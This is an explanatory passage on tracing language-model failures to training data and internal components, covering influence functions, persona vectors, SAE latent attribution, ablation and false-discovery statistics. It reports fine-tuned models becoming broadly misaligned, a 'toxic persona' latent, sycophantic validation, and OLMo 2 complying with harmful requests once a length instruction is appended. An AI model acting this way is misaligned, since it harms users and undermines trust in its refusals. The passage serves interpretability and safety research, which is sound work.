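The choice of φ matters too. Paulo and colleagues had the misaligned model answer 44 questions ten times each, and another language model scored the answers for harmfulness. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average for that question, so features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

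Using a single answer for φ can produce superficial matches. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried this with an answer that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The most influential topics in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they replaced φ with the model's activation along a direction for "evil", the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

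### Cheaper scores

One shortcut leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients directly. An example scores high if its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found this almost as good as EK-FAC for choosing which data to remove.

It's also possible to avoid gradients altogether by using a direction in the activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To get one, researchers average the model's activations on responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average on responses that don't. The score for a training example is then the projection difference:

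score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, x the prompt, y the response in the training data, y′ the response the model would have given anyway, and a the average activation at the chosen layer. If the training response scores 3 along the vector and the model's own response scores 0.5, the difference is 2.5. If both score 3, the difference is 0, since the example would not move the model along this direction.

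Kowal and colleagues showed that this score is a simplified influence function. They started from the version that uses a direction for φ, replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, and did the same with the terms that describe how the network's weights affect its activations. What remains is roughly the projection difference. Leaving out y′ as well gives an even cheaper score, the vector filter. They timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

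| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Influence function with a direction for φ | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. The faster scores worked well when the bad training data resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions or dangerous medical advice. They were much less reliable for maths problems with wrong solutions, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

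Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied a similar method to a developer's actual training data. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, fine-tuned it on examples and then trained it by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 378,341 pairs of responses. DPO pushes the model towards the accepted response in each pair and away from the rejected one. For a sample of pairs, the researchers computed how the activations differed between the two responses, and compared this with how DPO had changed the model's answers to ordinary users' prompts. Clustering the results revealed a failure they had not been looking for. After DPO, the model still refused harmful requests made on their own, but it complied about 7% of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

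They built a direction from 150 prompts that caused this failure and ranked all training pairs by their similarity to it. Many of the top pairs had reversed labels, with the compliant response marked as accepted and the refusal as rejected. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model rate every pair.

### Retraining without the candidates

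All of these scores identify only possible causes. To test whether the top-ranked examples cause the failure, researchers remove them, train again from the same starting point and measure the failure rate. They also need to compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen examples, because removing any examples shortens training and changes its course, which could itself affect the failure rate.

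Xiao and Aranguri did this for subsets of three sizes. They tested each retrained model on 120 harmful prompts with an added instruction and collected 100 responses to each prompt. The original model complied 7.6% of the time.

| How they chose the pairs to remove | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
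| Activation direction | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Ratings by a language model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Every ranking beats random removal, which is good evidence that the chosen pairs contribute to the failure. The best ranking depends on the size of the subset, and small differences may be noise. The three random removals range from 6.7% to 8.2%, a wider spread than suggested by the reported confidence intervals, which account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

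The random comparison matters even more for another repair, which swapped the accepted and rejected responses in 30,000 pairs instead of removing the pairs. When the pairs were chosen by the activation direction, compliance fell to 1.7%, which was 78% lower than in the original model. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced compliance, to 5.0%, and the reduction relative to that result is 67%. Swapping the labels also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal caused no such drop.

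Retraining takes a lot of compute because each subset needs its own run, and careful testing requires repeating each run. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filter, with four random starting points and three orderings of the data. This was feasible because they were only fine-tuning small added matrices on 5,900 examples. Xiao and Aranguri needed a full DPO run for each combination in the table, so they studied only one failure. Almost no one could repeat a pretraining run the size of Kimi K2's to test one subset.

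### Why removal can fail

A failure can persist after the removal of data that helped cause it, because the remaining data are enough to produce it. If 1,000 examples contain a bad habit and any 300 of them are enough for the model to learn it, removing any 500 will have little effect. That doesn't show that those 500 played no part. Ablation has the same problem when one attention head compensates for another.

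The bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied behaves much like this. A model trained on all of it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and one trained on a random 5%, or 295 examples, did so slightly more often. As this would suggest, removing a random 20% of the data changed almost nothing. Removing the 20% with the most influence only lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to nearly 55%.

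Training on a subset alone is a useful second test, since no other bad advice can make up for what is missing. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on only the most influential 10% of examples, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a random 10%. With the least influential 10%, it was about 20 points lower than with the random 10%. The examples therefore differ considerably in their effect, although the removal test makes the differences look small.

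Some of the redundant training examples behind a behavior may come from an earlier stage of training. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learned to represent harmful characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning only brings them out. Filtering the fine-tuning data could not remove those representations.

A successful removal also doesn't show which qualities of the examples matter. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the bad advice for qualities such as subtlety and potential harm. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the relationship was only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

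A developer also can't save money by ranking the training examples with one model and using that ranking to filter the data for another. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds, the rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other subjects. Filtering with another model's ranking generally had a smaller effect than filtering with the model's own.

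Outside researchers can seldom run these tests, because the tests require the training data and a copy of the model from before the training stage in question. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models that came with both. For most open models, outside researchers have only the finished weights, so they have to look for the origin of a failure in the network's components.

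## How are internal components ranked as candidates?

Researchers can screen components with several scoring formulas. Some use only the activations recorded on failures and successes. Others also use gradients, which estimate how the output would respond if the component changed. The formulas that take the most compute start from real ablations. Two reasonable formulas can put quite different components at the top of the list.

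### Differences in average activation

The simplest score is a component's average activation on failures minus its average activation on successes. It needs only one run of the model per record, but it favours components whose activations are generally large. Suppose latent A averages 12 on failures and 10 on successes, with a standard deviation of 8, and latent B averages 0.5 on failures and 0.1 on successes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference is 2 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks higher, even though its values on failures and successes overlap almost completely.

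Dividing by the standard deviation corrects this. A then scores 0.25 and B scores 2. Slice Finder uses nearly the same effect size for groups of records. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses a version for paired inputs, where each pair is a search query and its longer rewrite. It averages each latent's change from query to rewrite across the pairs, then divides by the standard deviation of those changes. A latent that rises slightly in nearly every pair can therefore outrank one that rises a lot in a few.

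Activations also differ from token to token, so the researcher has to decide which tokens to use. If a latent has an activation of 50 on one token of a 1,000-token prompt and zero elsewhere, its average is only 0.05.

A more basic weakness is that the score treats each component separately. For example, a model might fail when exactly one of two neurons is active and succeed otherwise. If the four combinations of active and inactive are equally common, each neuron is active in half of the failures and half of the successes. Both neurons therefore get a score of zero, although together they predict every failure.

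### Training a classifier that keeps few components

Logistic regression uses all the components at once. It predicts the probability of failure from a weighted sum of their activations:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …))

Here a₁ is the activation of the first component, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. With 100,000 neurons and 10,000 answers, many sets of weights fit the log perfectly, so researchers add a penalty that increases with the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), where λ sets its strength.

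The L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction error faster than it increases the penalty. A penalty on the squared weights pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves most weights small but not zero. The components with non-zero weights become the candidates.

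In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained such a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its inputs were 32,768 SAE latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model. About 1,400 latents kept a non-zero weight, and the classifier labeled 76% of the reviews correctly.

The selection is arbitrary when components are correlated. If two neurons always have the same activation and their weights must total 2, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. In real data the neurons differ slightly, and chance differences in the sample often decide which one is selected. A neuron left off the list may therefore be as closely associated with failure as one on it. Logistic regression also can't detect the pair of neurons from the earlier example,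 because it only adds their contributions.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses duplicated variables to show that a component can predict the output even when intervening on it has no effect. In the example, two components always have the same value in the log, but the output depends only on the second. A classifier that reads the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, when the actual effect is zero. A larger log would not show which component affects the output, because the two would have the same value there too.

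They also prove the more general result that a score based only on recorded activations and outputs can't always determine what an intervention will do. Ordinary prompts move a network's activations only in certain directions. One can construct two networks that give identical outputs on every recorded prompt but respond differently when an intervention pushes the activations in some other direction. Any such score would be the same for both networks.

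Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how well the classifier's weights match the latents' real effects. They steered GPT-2 with each of 116 latents and recorded the change in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The weights had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the signed change, so they gave some indication of the direction of a latent's effect. Their rank correlation with the size of the change was only 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

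The researchers also tried three more elaborate ways of dividing a classifier's prediction among its inputs, including the popular SHAP method. The three methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. These methods explain the classifier's decision, which may not depend on the same latents as GPT-2's. Agreement between several rankings is therefore poor evidence that the candidates matter, at least in this one small model.

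### Suspicious neurons and salient filters

Some early methods came from software engineering. To find a bug, programmers can run a set of tests and record which lines of code each test executes. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it often and passing tests rarely do. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this idea to neural networks by treating a neuron as executed when its activation is above a threshold. One of the formulas they borrowed is called Ochiai:

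Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) × (af + as))

In this formula, af is the number of failures on which the neuron is active, nf is the number on which it is inactive, and as is the number of successes on which it is active. The neuron in the first example scores 600 / √(1,000 × 1,500) = 0.49. The table compares this neuron with two others and adds a second formula, Tarantula, which divides a neuron's rate of activity on failures by the sum of its rates on failures and successes.

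| Neuron | Active on failures | Active on successes | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (from the first example) | 600 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| B (active only on failures) | 100 of 1,000 | 0 of 9,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| C (always active) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 9,000 of 9,000 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failures on which a neuron is active (60% for A) and the failure rate when it is active (40% for A). It gives B and C the same score, although C's activity provides no information about failure. Tarantula ranks B first, even though B is inactive on 90% of failures. A developer who wants to account for most failures would prefer Ochiai's ranking, while one looking for a rare but clear-cut cause would prefer Tarantula's.

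The formulas also give different results on real networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and another formula, Barinel, often flagged the same neurons, while Tarantula flagged different ones, particularly in convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier). None of these formulas accounts for how active a neuron is once it passes the threshold, so a neuron that is always active but twice as active on failures gets the same score as C.

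Eniser and colleagues worked with very small networks, and those that classified handwritten digits had only 150 or 160 neurons in their hidden layers. To test the ranking, the researchers slightly altered correctly classified images to increase the activation of the most suspicious neurons. In one digit network, accuracy on the altered images was 20% when they targeted the ten neurons ranked highest by Ochiai, and 75% when they targeted ten random neurons. This is good evidence that overactivity in the highly ranked neurons can produce errors. It doesn't show that these neurons caused the errors used to compute the ranking, because nobody switched them off on the images that the network originally misclassified.

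Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used gradients instead of activations. For each misclassified image, they calculated how sensitive the loss was to every weight in the network. They then averaged the size of these gradients over each filter, a group of weights that responds to a particular visual pattern. Filters in the early layers have large gradients on almost every image, so the researchers standardised the result:

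saliency = (gradient size on this image − average gradient size on all images) / standard deviation

For example, a filter scores 0.2 if its gradient size on this image is 0.30, its average is 0.28 and its standard deviation is 0.10. A filter with a gradient size of 0.05 scores 4 if its average and standard deviation are both 0.01, because the gradient is unusually large for that filter.

Levin and colleagues also switched off the filters they had found. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, removing the 100 most salient filters lowered the network's confidence in its wrong answer by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. The best result came from removing around 30, which corrected 12% of the errors. Removing more corrected fewer, because the same filters also help the network recognise the image. A large gradient shows where a small change in the weights would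 reduce the loss most, which may be in a filter that could compensate for a fault elsewhere. Calculating the gradient also requires the correct label, and many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer.

### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

OpenAI has used SAE latents to study emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful answers beyond the subject of the bad advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for latents that had become more active. This approach is called model diffing, and theirs had four steps:

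1. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning, and recorded the activations of 2.1 million SAE latents at the middle layer.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. A latent's number is its rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these they tried 15 strengths, chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the largest effects.
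4. They looked at the texts on which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represents.

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), it removed almost all the misalignment from the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not from the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

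The latents also differed in the kind of harm they produced, which a single misalignment score would not show. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas latent 31, which relates to satire, could cause factual errors.

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions.

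The activation ranking itself was much less successful at identifying causes. None of the nine latents whose activation had increased more than latent 10's made the final list, but the latent ranked 573rd did. The researchers selected latents mostly by steering. Because they steered with only the top 1,000 latents in the ranking, they would have missed any influential latent whose activation had changed less.

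OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The one with the largest drop is normally very active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Restoring it by steering brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, many of the latents that could realign a model this way did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. Screening only for increases would miss these latents, and testing them only by steering the original model would underrate them.

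Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a language model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the latents using the fine-tuning examples instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent fell to 58th, and two of the final ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

### Estimating the effect of removing a latent

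Model diffing needs a closely related model that doesn't show the failure, and the latents that changed most may not be the ones that cause it. To avoid both limitations, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a single model and compared two of its answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the difference in probability between the two answers.

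The exact way to measure a latent's contribution is to remove it and measure how the answer's probability changes. Removal here means mean ablation, which sets the latent to its average value over a large number of prompts. The average is often a better baseline than zero because, if a latent is normally close to 5, a value of 0 would be unusual and could disturb the network.

Let a be the vector of activations at one token, ā the average vector, and d the latent's direction, with a length of 1. The latent's strength at this token is x = a · d, and its average strength is x̄ = ā · d. Let L be the log-loss of the answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The effect of mean ablation is then

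ΔL = L(x̄) − L(x)

If ΔL is positive, removing the latent makes the answer less probable, so the latent was supporting it. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every latent. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that by treating the loss as a straight line between x and x̄:

L(x̄) ≈ L(x) + L′(x) × (x̄ − x)

L′(x) is the slope of the loss as the latent's strength changes. By the chain rule, it equals g · d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole activation vector. Substituting this gives the attribution score:

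ΔL ≈ (g · d) × (x̄ − x) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose a latent has a strength of 6 at some token, compared with an average of 1, and the slope is −0.02. The score is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Removing the latent should raise the log-loss by 0.1, which makes the answer about 10% less probable.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over all the tokens in the prompt, once for the misaligned answer and once for the acceptable one. They subtracted the acceptable answer's average from the misaligned answer's, then averaged the difference over many pairs of answers. The activations on the prompt's tokens are the same for both answers, because the model computes them before it writes either one, so only the gradients differ. A latent therefore scores high if its strength on the prompt is above average and increasing it would favour the misaligned answer over the acceptable one.

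The first case study had 35 pairs, or 70 answers, and about 2 million latents. Testing every latent exactly would take at least 2,000,000 × 70 = 140 million forward passes, even if each pass removed a latent from all tokens at once. The approximation needs only 70 forward and 70 backward passes, one of each per answer, to get the activations and gradients for every latent, and the remaining work is multiplication.

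### When the approximation fails

The formula is accurate only if the slope stays nearly constant between the latent's actual strength and its average. It is badly wrong when the network's response has levelled off. For example, suppose an output follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the strength of a latent, and that strength is 8 with an average of 0. Removing the latent lowers the output from nearly 1 to 0.5, but the slope at 8 is only about 0.0003, so the formula predicts a drop of less than 0.003. A latent with a very strong effect can therefore be missing from the candidates. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values, which requires more passes.

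Guo and colleagues measured how far the approximation holds in four language models, using tasks such as naming the capital of a country. The approximation closely matched the effect of small steering steps. At a steering strength equal to the latent's highest observed activation, it still predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

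Dupre la Tour and Mossing also simplified the method by measuring a latent's strength as the projection of the activations onto its direction, without using the part of the autoencoder that decides whether the latent is active. The 2 million directions lie in a space of far fewer dimensions, so many of them must overlap. A latent could therefore score high partly because its direction resembles that of a more important latent.

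### The two case studies

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked the latents by attribution difference over the 35 pairs and kept the top 100. For comparison, they took the top 100 by the ranking from the earlier work, which uses the activation difference between this model and a separate, aligned one. They then used each latent to steer the misaligned model away from misalignment and the aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

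The second study examined a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers had 148 pairs of answers and again compared the top 100 latents from each ranking.

In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from the unwanted behaviour than the activation list did, and the average effect was larger. This supports attribution as the better way to choose candidates, but the activation ranking compares two models, while the attribution ranking compares two answers from one model. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the paired answers rather than the gradients.

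The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. Steering with it also had the largest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. (The 53% must mean percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misalignment before steering.) The words most closely linked to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature, and were surprised that one latent could produce two such different failures.

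These percentages depend on GPT-5's grades. The provocative latent makes the model's language more aggressive and extreme, so GPT-5 could have marked some answers as misaligned mainly because of their tone. Human grades for a sample of the steered answers would help rule this out. Wang and colleagues did a similar check on the models they called misaligned, reading a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirming that most deserved the score.

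Steering also shows what a latent can do, which may differ from what it did in the original failure. For example, OpenAI's follow-up on helpful-assistant latents added each latent at every token, at 0.4 times the typical size of the whole activation vector. A latent may have been far weaker than that when the model first gave the harmful answer. OpenAI remarks that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", and steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

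Attribution is closer to the original event because it multiplies the slope by how far the latent was from its average. A ranking by slope alone would favour latents that could change the answer if they were active, even if they were inactive in the original event. The two rankings can differ greatly. In an image model examined in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the latent with the second-highest attribution score ranked only 146th by slope, because its slope was modest but its activation was very high. Attribution is still an estimate, and steering with the same latents doesn't check it directly. Ablating each of the 100 candidates on the original prompts would, and for 70 answers that takes only 7,000 forward passes.

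### An independent comparison

Guo and colleagues made this kind of check on ordinary tasks, not on failures. They ablated single latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the resulting change in the correct answer's probability with two predictions, one from gradients and one from a linear model fitted to the recorded activations. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient-based prediction had the correct direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the linear model.

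The linear model's figures look strangely low, since random guessing would get about half of the directions right. The main reason is probably that the model read only the last token of the prompt. Many of the latents are never active there, so it predicted no change for them, which the researchers counted as wrong. Linear models that read activations averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided this problem, but the effects they predicted were still too large overall.

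A highly ranked component can have less effect on a model's output than one ranked far lower. For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on recorded activations ranked one latent first, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it should not be treated as typical.

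Their test of whole lists of latents provides stronger evidence. They chose up to ten latents per task by each method and ablated them together on held-out prompts. For every combination of model and task, the latents chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the linear model's weights. In three of the four models, attribution also did better than the more sophisticated activation-based method from the Turkish example. A developer who can compute gradients therefore has little reason to rely on activation differences alone.

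### Fitting a model to random ablations

Gradients estimate the effect of changing one component while all the others stay the same, so they can miss components that back each other up. Suppose a network answers correctly as long as at least one of two attention heads works. Removing either head alone has no effect, so both look unimportant, even when the effect is measured exactly instead of estimated.

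Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, deal with this by removing many components at a time. Their method, COAR, switches off a random selection of components, records the output for a given input, and repeats this tens of thousands of times with new selections. It then fits a linear model to the results:

output ≈ b + the sum of w_i over all components i that are still switched on

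The weight w_i estimates how much component i adds to the output on average across the combinations. In the example of the two heads, let the output be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each head is removed half of the time, each gets a weight of 0.5, because removing one matters only when the other is removed too. If each is removed only 5% of the time, the weights shrink to 0.05. Removing a small share of components therefore makes backups hard to detect, while removing a large share may damage the network so much that its behaviour no longer resembles normal operation.

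Shah and colleagues tested the fitted models on new random ablations. For each image, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then compared it with the correlations from two methods that need less computation. One removes each component on its own, and the other uses a gradient to estimate the effect of removing it.

| Network | Components | Ablations per image | COAR | One at a time | Gradient |
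|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

COAR was best in all three networks. The test favours it, because the new ablations removed the same share of components as the ones used for fitting. Correlations fell when the ablations removed more components, up to 1.5 times as many in ResNet-18 and twice as many in the other two networks, but COAR stayed ahead. The low correlations for gradients don't contradict Guo and colleagues, who predicted the effect of changing one latent, whereas these tests removed hundreds or thousands of components together.

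To find components associated with a failure, Shah and colleagues calculated the weights for a set of failed inputs and for a reference set, and compared them with a t-statistic:

t = (average weight on failures − average weight on reference inputs) / √(variance on failures / number of failures + variance on reference inputs / number of reference inputs)

The output here is the margin by which the network scores the correct answer above the alternatives. A strongly negative t means that the component reduces this margin more on the failed inputs than elsewhere. Suppose a filter has an average weight of −0.3 on 10 failures and 0.1 on 10 reference images, with a variance of 0.04 in both sets. Then t = −0.4 / √0.008, or about −4.5, so the filter is a strong candidate.

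In one test, researchers deliberately caused a failure by adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in a training set. The trained network then classified many other objects as aeroplanes when the square was present. Its accuracy was 37% on pictures with the square and 89% on pictures without it. The researchers used only ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to choose 25 components to remove. Removing them raised accuracy on test pictures with the square to 84% and hardly changed accuracy on the others.

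They also corrected individual errors in ResNet-50. Removing three filters, for example, changed a wrong answer of "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". This is weaker evidence that the filters caused the error than the blue-square result, because with 22,720 filters to choose from, it may often be possible to find a few whose removal corrects one uncertain answer. In the blue-square case, the removal also worked on many pictures that weren't used to choose the components.

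The scores depend on how the researchers ablate components. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component's weights to zero shifts later activations into an unusual range rather than removing the component from the network. Each score is a prediction of how this disturbance changes the output.

The main obstacle to using random ablations on large language models is the compute they require. The three networks in the table needed between 2 and 22 ablations per component for every image. At the lowest of these rates, 2 million latents would require more than 4 million forward passes per answer, or roughly 340 million for 70 answers. That is more than twice as many as ablating each latent separately. Shah and colleagues found that COAR still outperformed methods that need less compute when it used two to five times fewer ablations, but even a fivefold reduction would leave roughly 68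 million passes. The method is more practical for a model's attention heads, which usually number in the hundreds or thousands, or for a few hundred latents already selected by attribution.

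## How many of the candidates are there by chance?

Some component will rank first even if none of them is related to the failure. To find out which candidates are real, researchers usually start by computing a p-value for each component, which is the probability that a component with no real association with failure would score at least as high by chance. A common convention is to accept components with a p-value below 0.05.

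That convention produces many false hits in a large screen. If a researcher tests 32,768 SAE latents and none of them is associated with failure, about 5% of them, or 1,638, will still have a p-value below 0.05.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false hits but can still leave many. Suppose 100 of the latents are associated with failure and the threshold is 0.001. If the test has 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of real associations, it finds 80 of them. It also accepts 0.1% of the other 32,668 latents, or about 33. So 33 of the 113 hits, or 29%, are false, even though every hit has a p-value below 0.001. If only 10 latents were associated with failure, the same threshold would produce 8 real hits and about 33 false ones.

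### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall level of 0.05, a component needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. This keeps the probability of one or more false hits to at most 5%. With 32,768 latents, the threshold falls to about 0.0000015, and many real associations would not have a p-value that low.

A researcher who plans to test the candidates by experiment can usually tolerate a few false ones, and so can use the 1995 Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate (FDR). The false discovery proportion of a list is the fraction of its discoveries that are false, or zero if the list is empty. The FDR is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the study.

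The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with

k × q / m

where m is the number of tests and q is the FDR that the researcher is willing to accept. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts that component and every component with a smaller p-value. Here are ten p-values with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
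|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | accept | accept | reject |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | accept | accept | reject |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.020 | accept | reject | reject |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.025 | accept | reject | reject |
| 6–10 | above 0.2 | 0.030–0.050 | reject | reject | reject |

The limits come from estimating what share of the selected components are false. If none of the ten components were real, we would expect 10 × 0.012 = 0.12 of them to have a p-value of 0.012 or less. The researcher has three, so roughly 0.12 / 3 = 4% of these should be false. At 0.048, the expected number is 0.48 and the researcher has five, so the estimated share is nearly 10%, which is more than the 5% allowed.

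The FDR is an average, so the share of false associations in any one list can differ from it. An FDR of 10% could mean that nine studies report only real associations and a tenth reports only false ones.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used the procedure in an early search for specialised groups of neurons in image classifiers. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. With 19 comparisons, the lowest p-value a group can get is 1 in 20, which is too weak to survive a correction for many groups. They combined the results for all the groups in each network into one p-value, then applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the combined values. The groups were more important to the network's performance than random ones more often than expected by chance, but a combined test can't show which groups were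 special.

### Correlated components and repeated tokens

Benjamini-Hochberg's basic guarantee assumes independent tests, although it also holds for some kinds of positive correlation. Components in the same network are rarely independent. Suppose 200 latents all respond to programming code in slightly different ways, and code is overrepresented by chance among the failures in one log. All 200 may be hits in that log and none in another, so the number of false hits varies far more than it would with independent latents. Even if the link between code and failure is real, the 200 hits amount to one finding.

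Repeated tokens cause a worse problem because they distort each p-value. A log of 200 prompts with 500 tokens each contains 100,000 activations per latent, but tokens from the same prompt share a topic and an outcome. Treating them as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of about

1 + (n − 1) × r

where n is the number of tokens per prompt and r is the correlation between a latent's activations on two tokens of the same prompt. If r is 0.1, the factor is about 51, and the 100,000 tokens carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. The standard error then comes out about seven times too small. A difference of one standard error, which chance produces about a third of the time, would look like seven standard errors.

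Researchers can fix this by reducing each prompt to a single number, such as the latent's average or highest activation, before computing a p-value. If an agent attempts the same task ten times, they should likewise combine the ten attempts into one number.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Screening also exaggerates effects. Suppose a log has 200 failures and 200 successes, and none of the 32,768 latents is associated with failure. Each latent's standardised difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.1. If the latents are independent, the largest difference will typically be about 0.4. A researcher who estimated the effect from the same data would think it moderate, but that latent's expected difference on new data is zero. Real effects also shrink on new data, because the latents at the top of the list usually got there partly by luck.

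*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in interpretability research, mentions that choosing and testing candidates on the same data led to spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour in neuroscience.

Testing the candidates on held-out data solves the problem. Guo and colleagues, for example, selected their latents on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on 1,755 others. Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each step, but it makes the correction much milder. A researcher who tests 20 candidates on the held-out data needs a p-value of 0.0025 under Bonferroni, instead of 0.0000015. This works only if the held-out data isn't used to select the candidates. Someone who revises the list after seeing the results needs new held-out data.

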